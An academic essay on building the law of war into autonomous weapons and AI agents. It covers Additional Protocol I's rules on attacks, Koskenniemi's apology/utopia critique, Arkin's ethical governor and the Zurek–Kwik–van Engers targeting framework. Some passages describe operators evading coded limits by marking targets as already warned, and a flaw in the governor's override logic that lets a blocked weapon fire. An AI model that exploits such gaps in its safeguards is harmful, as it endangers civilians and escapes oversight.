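# Coding the law of war into AI systems: treaty-following machines between apology and utopia

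## What the law of war asks, and what it means to code it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, is the set of treaty and customary rules on how parties may fight an armed conflict and whom they must spare. It applies equally to both sides, whichever started the war. Coding the law of war means building some of these rules into a weapon or another AI system, so that the machine will not carry out an unlawful attack, whoever orders it. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways to do this.

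The legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi described two charges against international law. A legal rule may follow the conduct and wishes of states so closely that it gives no grounds for criticising them (apology), or it may stand so far from them that nothing shows it to bind anyone (utopia). Koskenniemi was writing about legal argument, but a machine programmed to follow the law could fail in the same two ways. It might refuse only what its owner would have refused anyway, or it might apply a law so strict that no armed force would deploy it.

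Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, traces the modern law of war to the Battle of Solferino on 24 June 1859, where some 300,000 soldiers fought for fifteen hours, leaving 6,000 dead and more than 35,000 wounded or missing. Henry Dunant, a Swiss who happened to be in the area, described the aftermath in a book and worked to create an impartial body to care for the wounded. That body, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), was founded in 1863, and the first Geneva Convention followed a year later. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 dealt with the fighting itself. States overhauled the Geneva Conventions in 1949 and added two Protocols in 1977. The first, *Additional Protocol I*, contains most of the rules on attacks that a targeting machine would have to follow.

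Autonomous weapons still have no treaty of their own. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular types of weapon, agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons. They gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although a resolution backed by 163 states had called for such negotiations a month earlier (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A group of governmental experts will recommend the instrument's legal form. For now, a machine meant to follow the law has to follow the general rules, which drafters wrote in the 1970s for human commanders.

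### The rules on attacks

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence" (Article 49). A machine that only shoots back is therefore subject to the same rules as one that strikes first.

The first of these rules is distinction. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other listed groups of fighters (Article 50). Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction,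 capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time (Article 52(2)). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can count as a military objective while it is used this way, but is otherwise a civilian object, so its legal status can change even if it looks the same to a sensor.

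Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

The Protocol sets out two presumptions for an attacker who cannot tell whether a target is lawful. In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). In case of doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)). These presumptions are the closest the Protocol comes to an instruction for a program that lacks information, but neither article specifies how much doubt triggers them.

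Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target may also harm nearby civilians. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the test is what was foreseeable before the attack. On the ICRC's reading, the forecast of harm must include reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as those that follow from damage to a city's infrastructure. The Protocol gives no unit for measuring harm or military advantage, and no ratio between them.

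Article 57 lists the precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. They must also choose means and methods with a view to avoiding civilian harm, or at least minimizing it, and refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 57(2)(b) then requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Unlike the planning duties, this duty does not specify who must carry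 it out, which leaves some room to ask whether a machine could.

Fighters are also protected once they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It extends to anyone whom the attacker "in the circumstances, should" have recognised as hors de combat, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

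The defender also has duties. Article 58 requires each party to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as shields. If a defender breaks these rules, the attacker's obligations toward civilians still apply (Article 51(8)).

| Rule | What the attacker must do | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule in the ICRC's numbering |
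|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 |
| Doubt | Presume civilian status | Articles 50(1), 52(3) | 6, 10 |
| Proportionality | Refrain if expected civilian harm would be excessive | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
| Precautions | Verify, minimise harm, warn, cancel | Article 57 | 15 to 21 |
| Hors de combat | Spare those out of the fight | Article 41 | 47 |

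### States outside the Protocol, and what custom adds

Most states have joined the Protocol, including China, France and Germany. The ICRC (2024) counted 174 parties in June 2024, and Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* gives 175 a year later. Several important military powers have not joined. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed.

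These states must still follow the rules, because international law also comes from custom. A customary rule arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and in general it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. An ICRC study sets out customary IHL in numbered rules, and the ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons pairs the Protocol's articles on attacks with those numbers, as in the last column of the table. On this view, the United States and Israel must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions when they use drones, much as France must.

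Treaty and custom match less closely on some points. The ICRC attributes the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt to the Protocol. The duty it states more generally is weaker: to assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. A state can also accept a customary rule without accepting the Protocol's wording of it. This may seldom matter for an ordinary soldier, but a programmer needs a particular text, and two allies who both promise that their machines will obey IHL could end up using different texts.

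### Three kinds of machine

Autonomous weapons are only one military application of AI, and Yordanova warns against equating the two, as press coverage often does. Three kinds of machine matter here, and they differ in the role the human plays.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. There is no internationally agreed definition, but this one is close to the ICRC's and to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, software compares the readings with a stored target profile, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Such a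 weapon does not need AI, and the definition covers landmines and some of the close-in guns that defend against incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under the watch of an operator who can intervene, although the trend is towards a wider range of targets and settings.

With a decision-support system, the software recommends or ranks military actions and a person decides. In a June 2026 statement, which EIN Presswire carried as *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war*, the ICRC says these tools may identify people or objects, assess patterns of behaviour, recommend operations and predict events. It warns that they speed up decisions and sometimes leave less time to verify a target or weigh proportionality. A person who approves recommendations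 very quickly still counts as the decision-maker, but may add little to what the software proposed.

A general AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works through the steps by itself. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. An armed force could use one to sift intelligence, plan a mission, draft orders or steer a drone, even if its makers did not design it for war. This category overlaps with the other two because they are defined by the human's role, while this one is defined by the technology. An agent that proposes targets to an officer works as a decision-support system. If it picks the target and releases the weapon without a human decision in between, it is part of an autonomous weapon.

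There is dispute over whether the law lets a machine do any of the judging. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so an armed force may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to evaluate and judge. The ICRC takes the second view and holds that commanders cannot let a machine decide whether an attack is lawful. A machine that reliably spares the right people does all that the rules on attacks require under the first reading, but under the second, coded law can only support a commander's judgement.

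### Four things that coding the law can mean

Putting the law of war into a machine can mean quite different things. The most literal is hard-coding, in which engineers translate legal rules into formal conditions that a program checks before it acts. Such a program might withhold fire unless the target matches a military vehicle, no protected building stands within the blast radius, and the estimate of civilian deaths stays under a set limit. Anyone with access to the program can read and test these conditions. But someone has to choose the limit, and the Protocol does not give a number. The ICRC goes further and says that assessments such as whether a person is a civilian cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile.

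A developer can also train a model on legal material such as treaties, military manuals, court judgments and worked examples of lawful and unlawful orders. The aim is a model that tends to act as the law requires. This disposition is spread over the model's numerical parameters, and no line of the program states the rule. Testers can therefore measure how often the model gets a case right, but cannot look up the version of the rule it has learned.

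Another design keeps the law outside the model as a text. The agent receives the treaty, applies it to the facts when it has to act, and refuses any action it judges to be a breach. This is the idea behind treaty-following AI, which obeys its principals (the people or bodies it works for) unless a designated treaty forbids the action. Everyone can see which words the agent is supposed to follow, but the agent interprets them internally, one case at a time.

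Design limits require no legal reasoning by the machine, because designers and commanders do it beforehand and then restrict what the weapon can strike, where, for how long and how many times. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and would confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of each operation and keep these weapons away from civilians. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time or, where that is not feasible, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves. The treaty would restrict targets because sensors can mistake civilian objects for military ones, and the risk depends on the target. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely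 to hit a merchant ship, but a profile of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Limits of this sort are much older than computers. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines required mines to be designed to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they hold fewer than ten submunitions, each built to engage a single target object and to destroy or deactivate itself electronically. In both cases, states wrote legal limits into hardware that had no understanding of the law.

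One system can combine these approaches. A drone might carry an agent that reads the treaty, while a separate mechanism that the agent cannot alter keeps the drone inside a fixed area. The claim that a machine "follows the law of war" is vague unless the speaker specifies which of these designs they mean.

### The truck beside the house

In a hypothetical case, a deploying state (the state that uses the machine and gives it instructions) sends a drone to destroy an enemy ammunition truck beside a house. Ten residents are inside, and each has a 0.3 chance of being killed if the drone strikes. A man with a rifle near the truck may be surrendering.

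## Apology and utopia: the two charges against international law

If the drone holds its fire, the deploying state may object that it never accepted any law requiring this, which is the charge of utopia. If the drone strikes, the government of the people in the house may object that the program only repeats what the deploying state wanted, which is the charge of apology. In *From Apology to Utopia*, Koskenniemi (1989) found both charges throughout international law and argued that every legal argument is open to one or the other.

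He had worked in Finland's foreign ministry, often on United Nations matters. In *Epilogue (2005)*, which he wrote for the book's reissue, he recalls that no academic treatment captured the legal argument he had seen there, which was both formally rigorous and politically open-ended.

### How the argument runs

Meier (2021), in *Indeterminacy of International Law?*, starts the argument from liberal political thought, which emerged between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries as people lost faith in a theological and moral order standing over everyone. If no such order ranks people's values, nobody's values outrank anybody else's, and individuals are free and equal. A society still has to overrule individuals sometimes, but on liberal premises it can justify this only by appealing to the individuals themselves, through neutral rules they helped make.

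Liberal writers applied the same picture to states, and Article 2(1) of the UN Charter refers to their "sovereign equality". It follows that a rule of international law must be concrete, which means it rests on what states do, want or accept and is not just somebody's morality. It must also be normative, binding a state even against its will, because otherwise it would only describe how states behave.

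Each requirement undercuts the other. If consent is the only ground of a rule, the rule stops binding any state that declares it no longer consents. Under sovereign equality, nobody else may say what a state truly wants, so a lawyer cannot reply that the state really does consent, or would if it considered its long-term interests. A rule that binds regardless of consent needs a source outside the states, such as natural justice, but liberal premises exclude any such source. Combining the two grounds also fails, because the more a rule depends on a state's will, the less it can bind the state against that will.

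Koskenniemi calls the two kinds of legal argument ascending and descending, as Thibault explains in Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017). An ascending argument derives the rule from what states do and accept, while a descending argument starts from a norm that stands above states and derives what they must do. Lawyers accused of apology turn to descending arguments, but these invite the charge of utopia, so the lawyers go back to arguing from the conduct of states.

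The argument for why treaties bind can quickly become circular. Treaties bind because states consent to them, and consent binds because of *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that states must keep their agreements. The safest explanation for that principle is that states accept it, which again relies on consent.

### An example from the law of war

Suppose another person is standing by the truck, and the drone's sensors cannot classify them as a soldier or a civilian. Article 50(1) of the Protocol would require the attacker to treat this person as a civilian. But the deploying state never joined the Protocol, and it has programmed the drone to treat unidentified adults near military vehicles as fighters. The drone kills the person, and the person's government protests.

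The deploying state argues from consent that the Protocol's presumption does not bind it, because it did not ratify the Protocol. The protesting government cannot win on those terms, so it makes a descending argument instead. It says that protection of civilians is a basic principle of humanity in war, and that the principle would protect nobody if states could escape it by declining to sign. The deploying state calls this utopian. Many people hold humane principles, it replies, but it asks who decided that this one includes a rule about doubt. To answer, the protesting government has to go back to what states do, and it points to the many states that have joined the Protocol. The deploying state replies that those states bound only themselves, and that its own practice has always been different. The protesting government can now make the charge of apology, because a rule that gives way to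 each state's practice hardly binds states at all.

Either side could have argued in the opposite direction. The deploying state might have invoked an inherent right to protect its soldiers, which is a descending argument, and the protesting government might have quoted the deploying state's past statements about civilians, which is an ascending one. A competent lawyer could make any of these arguments, and none of them settles the dispute.

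David Kennedy, an American scholar who developed a similar thesis in the 1980s, wrote out such an exchange between Australia and France over French nuclear tests, and Meier reproduces it. Australia appeals to the fairness of keeping one's word. France answers that nobody should have relied on a statement that was not a promise. Australia then turns to the facts and replies that ten states did rely on it.

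### What indeterminacy does and does not claim

Koskenniemi calls this condition indeterminacy, and he means something more radical than vague wording. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had already accepted that rules have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain fringe, where judges must use discretion. Koskenniemi's claim covers the core as well because, as Thibault explains, drawing on the epilogue, it concerns how lawyers justify decisions more than how they reach them.

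The difference matters to a programmer, who can remove vagueness. A program might treat a person as a fighter only if its confidence is above 95 per cent, and it would then give the same answer every time. But if someone asks why the figure is 95 and not 80, the programmer has to reply either that states accept 95 or that civilians deserve that much protection, and both replies are open to the objections in the example above.

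Koskenniemi writes in the epilogue that "it is possible to defend any course of action" with arguments that no professional could fault, but adds that the system in fact favours some outcomes over others, which he calls structural bias. Institutions have settled preferences that produce a mainstream answer to most questions, and Thibault notes that this answer usually favours the status quo. Critical Legal Thinking's *On Capitalism as Civilisation* (2022) defends the more limited idea of "structured indeterminacy", that international law can serve many political projects but not all.

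Koskenniemi's view of how much damage indeterminacy does seems to have softened. In the original text he concluded that it made international law "useless" for justifying or criticising what states do. By 2005 he was calling it "an absolutely central aspect" of the law's acceptability. In *Uniting Pragmatism and Theory in International Legal Scholarship*, d'Aspremont (2006) reads this as a defence of pluralism. Koskenniemi adds in *A Response* (2006) that oppositions such as law and fact, or justice and will, are not problems to be solved, because without them there would be no international law to practise. Still, in a 2009 essay, *The politics of international law*, he describes himself as committed as ever to the indeterminacy thesis, although his attention had moved to the structural biases of institutions.

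### Objections and replies

Most critics attack the argument's assumptions or consequences rather than its core, but Meier names two exceptions. Vaughan Lowe holds that arguments which do not rely on consent are not wholly utopian, and Lea Brilmayer holds that concreteness and normativity need not contradict each other. An ordinary promise suggests how the two could be compatible, since people make promises freely and remain bound by them even when they would rather not be. A defender of Koskenniemi can answer that the duty to keep promises does not itself come from a promise. That is true, but it shows only that consent cannot be the whole foundation, and a working legal system may not need a foundation of that kind.

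Iain Scobbie thinks Koskenniemi is wrong to assume that a legal system should express one consistent political theory. He sees it as a patchwork of policies held by the people who practise in it. D'Aspremont agrees with Koskenniemi that consent cannot explain its own binding force, but thinks the contradiction affects only this question about ultimate foundations. He observes that parties before international courts argue almost entirely from consent. In his view, states comply with the rules, and the rules can operate as a coherent system whatever their theoretical weaknesses. He admits that appealing to what states actually do may look like apology.

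Practitioners disagree about whether the contradiction is remote from their work. Rajagopal (2006), in *Martti Koskenniemi's From Apology to Utopia*, writes that the claim made little impression on him as a student, and that he saw only in practice how much depends on the distinction between normativity and concreteness. The setting may partly explain the disagreement. States that appear before an international court have usually accepted its authority, so it is natural to argue from consent there. Disputes over a single air strike seldom reach such a court, and the attacker may deny that the rule binds it.

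The most serious objection to the indeterminacy thesis is that many cases are easy. Meier, who began his book to defend the thesis and ended up criticising it, imagines that 150,000 Russian soldiers with 3,000 tanks cross into Kazakhstan after years of peace and advance to the capital, killing thousands of civilians on the way. If Koskenniemi is right, even the illegality of this invasion is indeterminate. Meier accepts that a clever lawyer could take apart the argument that the invasion is illegal. But international lawyers mostly do not, and he denies that this is because they are lazy or incompetent. He argues that legal texts get their meaning from interpretive communities, groups of people who share assumptions about how to read them, so a case is easy when those assumptions leave no room for doubt and hard when communities disagree.

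The law of war has easy cases too. Kennedy asked American officers in Iraq how many civilians an attack may kill in order to kill one enemy combatant. They could not answer directly, but they could identify some clear cases, and a corporal judged that twenty-five women and children would be too many. A rule with no agreed number may therefore still exclude some attacks.

Koskenniemi has conceded much of this. In a passage of the epilogue that Meier quotes, he calls his critique "weak" because little seems to depend on it, and says that the core of international law lies in practice, where it works. We should also expect easy cases if there is structural bias, since lawyers who share settled preferences will answer many questions the same way. Meier and Koskenniemi still disagree about how to regard that agreement. Meier thinks that agreement in practice is the only determinacy law could have,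 and concludes that the indeterminacy thesis must be abandoned. Koskenniemi thinks the agreement conceals a choice that could have gone the other way.

These positions differ less than they seem to for someone writing a program, because both scholars hold that the text of a treaty does not settle how it applies, and that stability comes from the people who use it. Copying the Protocol into a drone would therefore not determine what the drone should do. The drone would also need some group's way of reading the Protocol, and the corporal's army may read it differently from another army.

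Critics also complain that the book changes nothing. In *A Response*, Koskenniemi replies by describing a dance performance he saw in Helsinki in the late 1980s, in which the dancers crossed the stage in slow motion for almost six hours. The steps stayed the same, but their meaning changed as the dancers tired and the audience passed from surprise to boredom to admiration. Likewise, he argues, invoking sovereignty in 1873 was a different act from invoking it in 2006. He wants to show lawyers what they are doing so that they do it better. This answers the charge that nothing can change, but it gives little help to anyone who has to choose the wording of a rule.

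### The same words in the debate about weapons

In debates about military AI, "apologist" is also used more loosely for someone who defends autonomous weapons, and "utopian" for someone who expects machines to be perfect. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, describes attitudes to AI as ranging from extreme optimism, "or at least utopian engagement", to warnings of catastrophe, and finds that attitudes to AI in war span the same range more intensely. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, reports in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that his critics consider him too "techno-optimist". *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's work, argues that one can doubt the machines without "unjustified faith in the unassailable goodness of 'humanity'". MacIntosh (2017) argues that the highest ideals of law and morality require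 people to hand over adjudication and enforcement to robots.

These writers disagree about how well people and machines behave, or could behave. Koskenniemi's terms describe how a rule relates to the states it is supposed to bind, which is a separate question. An engineer with great faith in machines might build one that does whatever its owner wants, which would be apology in Koskenniemi's sense. Someone who distrusts machines might propose a rule for them that no state would accept, which would be utopia.

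### Two tests for a coded rule

No published work seems to apply these two charges to coded rules of war. The nearest is probably Bode's *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023), which takes from Koskenniemi the idea that the law on the use of force is indeterminate. Bode, an international relations scholar, argues that armed forces help to settle what the law leaves open through the weapons they build and the way they use them. Their practices gradually establish what counts as "appropriate" human control, sometimes out of public view, and without the uniformity that customary law requires. If she is right, a designer who codes "accepted practice" may be coding a standard that came from how earlier weapons were built and used.

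Koskenniemi examines whether a justification holds up, but a drone fires or holds fire without having to justify anything. Tests for a coded rule therefore have to cover what the machine would do and who has accepted the rule it applies.

The apology test asks whether the machine would ever refuse something that its deploying state wants. Counting refusals will not settle this, because a state that gives only lawful orders would never see one. The tester has to ask what the machine would do if the state came to want something unlawful. It also matters whose wishes are at issue. A drone that refuses a lieutenant who has exceeded his instructions is enforcing discipline, and the lieutenant's government will be glad of it. To pass, the drone must refuse an attack that the government itself wants and understands, and the encoded law must be the reason. (A drone that broke down at random would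 also frustrate its owner.)

These weapons are attractive partly because they obey. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that such machines are not afraid and "don't forget their orders". A weapon with only these qualities would fail the apology test.

The truck example shows how a more elaborate program could also fail. If ten residents each have a 0.3 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is three. Suppose the program holds fire above a certain number of expected deaths, and the deploying state chooses that number. If the state picks five because it wants strikes like this one to go ahead, and would raise the number to fifteen whenever it wanted a deadlier strike, the program only reflects what the state wants, however exact its arithmetic.

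An encoded reading passes the utopia test if some state has accepted it and would deploy the machine. If the makers set the limit at zero expected deaths, the drone would carry out almost no strikes in a town. But the Protocol forbids only excessive harm to civilians, so a state that joined it did not thereby accept a limit of zero. An armed force with other weapons would probably not deploy this drone.

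A government may endorse a strict reading of the law at a conference but never buy a machine that applies it. It may also reject a machine because of its price or poor sensors, which is not evidence against the reading. Asking whether "any state" would accept a reading is a weak test, because a country without armed forces could accept it without giving anything up. Acceptance by states likely to use the weapon is more informative. Explicit acceptance will be hard to find. *Warfare* notes that states are still struggling to agree on whether lethal autonomous weapons are permissible at all. Most of the evidence will have to be indirect, from ratified treaties, military manuals and official statements.

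### Whether the two failures exhaust the options

Koskenniemi's objection defeats legal arguments because they have to rest on a state's will and override it at the same time. A machine can pass both tests because it can do these things at different times. A government in peacetime has reasons to accept a limit on civilian deaths, for instance because it wants its enemies to observe the same limit. Months later, in battle, it may want to destroy a truck even though the strike would exceed that limit. A drone programmed with a limit that nobody in the field can reset will not carry out the strike. It overrides what the state now wants by applying a reading of the law that the state accepted earlier.

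Koskenniemi could still ask why the earlier decision should prevail over the later one. A lawyer would need a principle such as *pacta sunt servanda* to answer him. A software lock can make the drone follow the earlier decision without any such principle, but it does not answer the legal question. If the state can unlock the software, it can end the drone's refusal with an update, so the drone enforces the limit only as long as the state chooses to keep it.

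A machine can also fail both tests. Its makers might code a duty to give an hour's warning before every attack, which is stricter than anything states have agreed to. Its operators might then get round the rule by entering every target as already warned, so that the machine never refuses an attack.

The tests do not cover every fault. A drone may apply an accepted reading of the law, refuse its owner's orders whenever that reading requires, and still mistake a farmer's tractor for the ammunition truck. Kalpouzos would object to the idea that the law of war can be coded at all. Even a machine that made no mistakes might be objectionable. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on attacks better than people do, because the law permits but does not require force against legitimate targets, and a human being can choose to hold back.

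## Writing the rules as constraints on a weapon

Between 2006 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed and tested a robot controller that encoded parts of the law of war as explicit rules. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to *Communications of the ACM*. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), his final report to the Army, Arkin calls the result an artificial "conscience". He hoped it would lead to robots that behave more humanely than people under extreme stress.

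The project began with a survey of roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the general public. Of the respondents, 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 56 per cent opposed such a robot taking human life at all. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so these figures are weak evidence of wider opinion. The second part of the project was to build a machine that could refuse unethical orders.

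### The ethical governor

Arkin named the central component, the ethical governor, after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. The robot's ordinary control software finds a target and proposes a shot. The ethical governor sits between that software and the weapon and either allows the shot or blocks it.

Each rule in the governor is stored with its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is active on this mission, its meaning in plain English, and a logical formula that the program can evaluate. For example, the formula for the prohibition on attacking cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without permission from two people. The rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when to use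 force, go into a short-term memory for each mission and can include both prohibitions and obligations.

The robot's sensors assign a degree of certainty to each classification, and the mission planners set the required minimum beforehand. If a possible target falls below it, the robot holds fire and can manoeuvre for a better look. Otherwise the governor blocks the shot if any prohibition is true, and then blocks it if it finds no obligation to fire. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and alerts friendly troops to take a prisoner.

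The robot may therefore fire only if no rule prohibits the shot and some rule of engagement requires it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defend this on grounds of responsibility, arguing that it is clear who authorised the killing if the operator has read and accepted every obligation before the mission. Once the conditions are met, the governor requires the robot to fire unless an operator intervenes, so the robot lacks the freedom to hold back that *Programmed to Obey* values in people.

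After these checks, the program tries to reduce collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties on all sides. If the damage is still too high for the importance of the target, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and it does not fire if there are no weapons left to try.

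A table with five levels of military necessity sets how much collateral damage is too high. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 justifies low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration. High is the top category, so the table excludes nothing for a level 5 target. If a state were free to put any target at level 5, the governor would fail the apology test on this rule.

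### What the simulations showed

The team ran the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The cultural-property rule applied, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. A prohibition protected the hospital, but only the damage calculation protected the apartment building, so the governor could have accepted damage to the apartments if the convoy had been more important.

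The funeral was based on a real event from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban. Arkin and colleagues call that event the "ground truth" for the scenario. The right answer was whatever American commanders had decided, so a machine's reproducing that decision doesn't show that it would ever refuse them. The formula also goes further than the rule it encodes, so a state that accepts the rule doesn't thereby accept the formula. The formula forbids attacks on anything near cultural property, which would protect an artillery battery parked beside a museum, while the plain-English description forbids attacks on the property itself.

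The simulations showed that the logic gave the intended answers when the facts were correct. The simulator supplied those facts, so the tests could not show whether a real drone would get them right, and the team acknowledged that accurate identification in the fog of war was a major assumption of the research. Arkin and colleagues describe the work as "proof of concept only" and say that their constraints may not capture everything a battlefield requires. Arkin had been just as cautious in his first long report on the architecture, which called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

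### Overriding the governor

The design lets people overrule the governor in either direction. The operator can use a single command, without explanation, to stop a shot the governor has approved. Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must send separate coded authorisations to force a shot the governor has blocked. The operator first has to read each rule the shot would break, with the reasoning behind it, and tick it off. The software then records the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities.

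Arkin and colleagues take the idea of an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought a leader might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" but would have to bear the guilt. They are not sure the override should exist, and write that without it the system could err only by not firing.

They implement it with an exclusive-or function, under which the weapon can fire if the governor permits it or the operator has overridden the governor, but not if both are true. They do not discuss the problem this creates when the governor's decision changes. Suppose the operator overrides the governor to stop a shot, and the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws permission. If the override is still on, it reverses the refusal, and the weapon can fire. A real system would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed, or use separate switches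 for stopping and for firing.

With the override, the governor would restrain an operator who acts alone but not a government, which can always find two officers to authorise an attack. The report to outside authorities would at least make the breach harder to hide. Without the override, the government would have to change the long-term memory, which also takes two people.

A related program, the responsibility advisor, briefs the operator before the mission. It checks the operator's training, displays each obligation along with relevant past cases, lists any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and asks the operator to accept responsibility by typing their name. In the trial, an experimenter played a new user, and the program displayed the right rules. One mission recreated a video in which an American helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man, so the designers were willing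 to code rules that their own armed forces had probably broken. The team left it to later experiments to test whether such briefings change what operators do.

Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that the project had been "a hard sell" with the Army, and the magazine reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use his system. The ideas moved into civilian robotics instead. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue that robots in eldercare and childcare also need moral limits. Arkin told Robohub that he had meant the architecture to apply across different circumstances, and his laboratory later adapted it for the care of people with Parkinson's disease.

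### A framework built on the targeting cycle

The governor applied the rules to facts supplied by other software. Three researchers in the Netherlands, Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, later described the whole chain from raw intelligence to legal verdict. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) sets out the legal tests. In December 2022, the three published a six-page conference paper with a fourth author, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* Their fullest account is *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). They object that Arkin's robot relies purely on explicit rules, deals more with morality than with law, and has no connection to systems that learn from data.

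The framework starts from the targeting cycle, the procedure by which NATO commanders set goals, choose targets, match weapons to them, attack, and assess the results. Lawyers already have a place in this cycle, so the framework takes over the legal checks that commanders make. It checks a "decision", meaning a complete combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery.

The framework has two parts. The "cognitive" part lists the available decisions, predicts what each might lead to, and scores those outcomes for military advantage and civilian welfare. It can use neural networks that nobody fully understands. The "reasoning" part uses explicit rules to apply the legal tests to the scores. Zurek and colleagues justify the split by what the law requires of human commanders. A commander must be able to show that an attack passed the tests, but need not explain exactly how much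 weight they gave to each injured civilian, such as a waiter in a hotel.

Because results are uncertain, the program works with expected scores. It multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. If a strike has a 0.8 chance of destroying a truck worth ten points of military advantage, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected advantage is eight. Each decision then has to pass five tests:

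- Choice of target, from Article 57(3) of the Protocol: if two targets offer a similar advantage, the program rejects the one that would cause more civilian harm.
- Proportionality: civilian harm divided by military advantage must not exceed a limit, *p*.
- Minimisation: the program selects the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.
- Treaties: it rejects weapons that are unlawful in themselves or that a treaty forbids the state to use.
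- Goals: it rejects decisions that would not achieve what the commander wants.

If several decisions pass, the program ranks them by military advantage. If none does, no available attack satisfies both the law and the commander.

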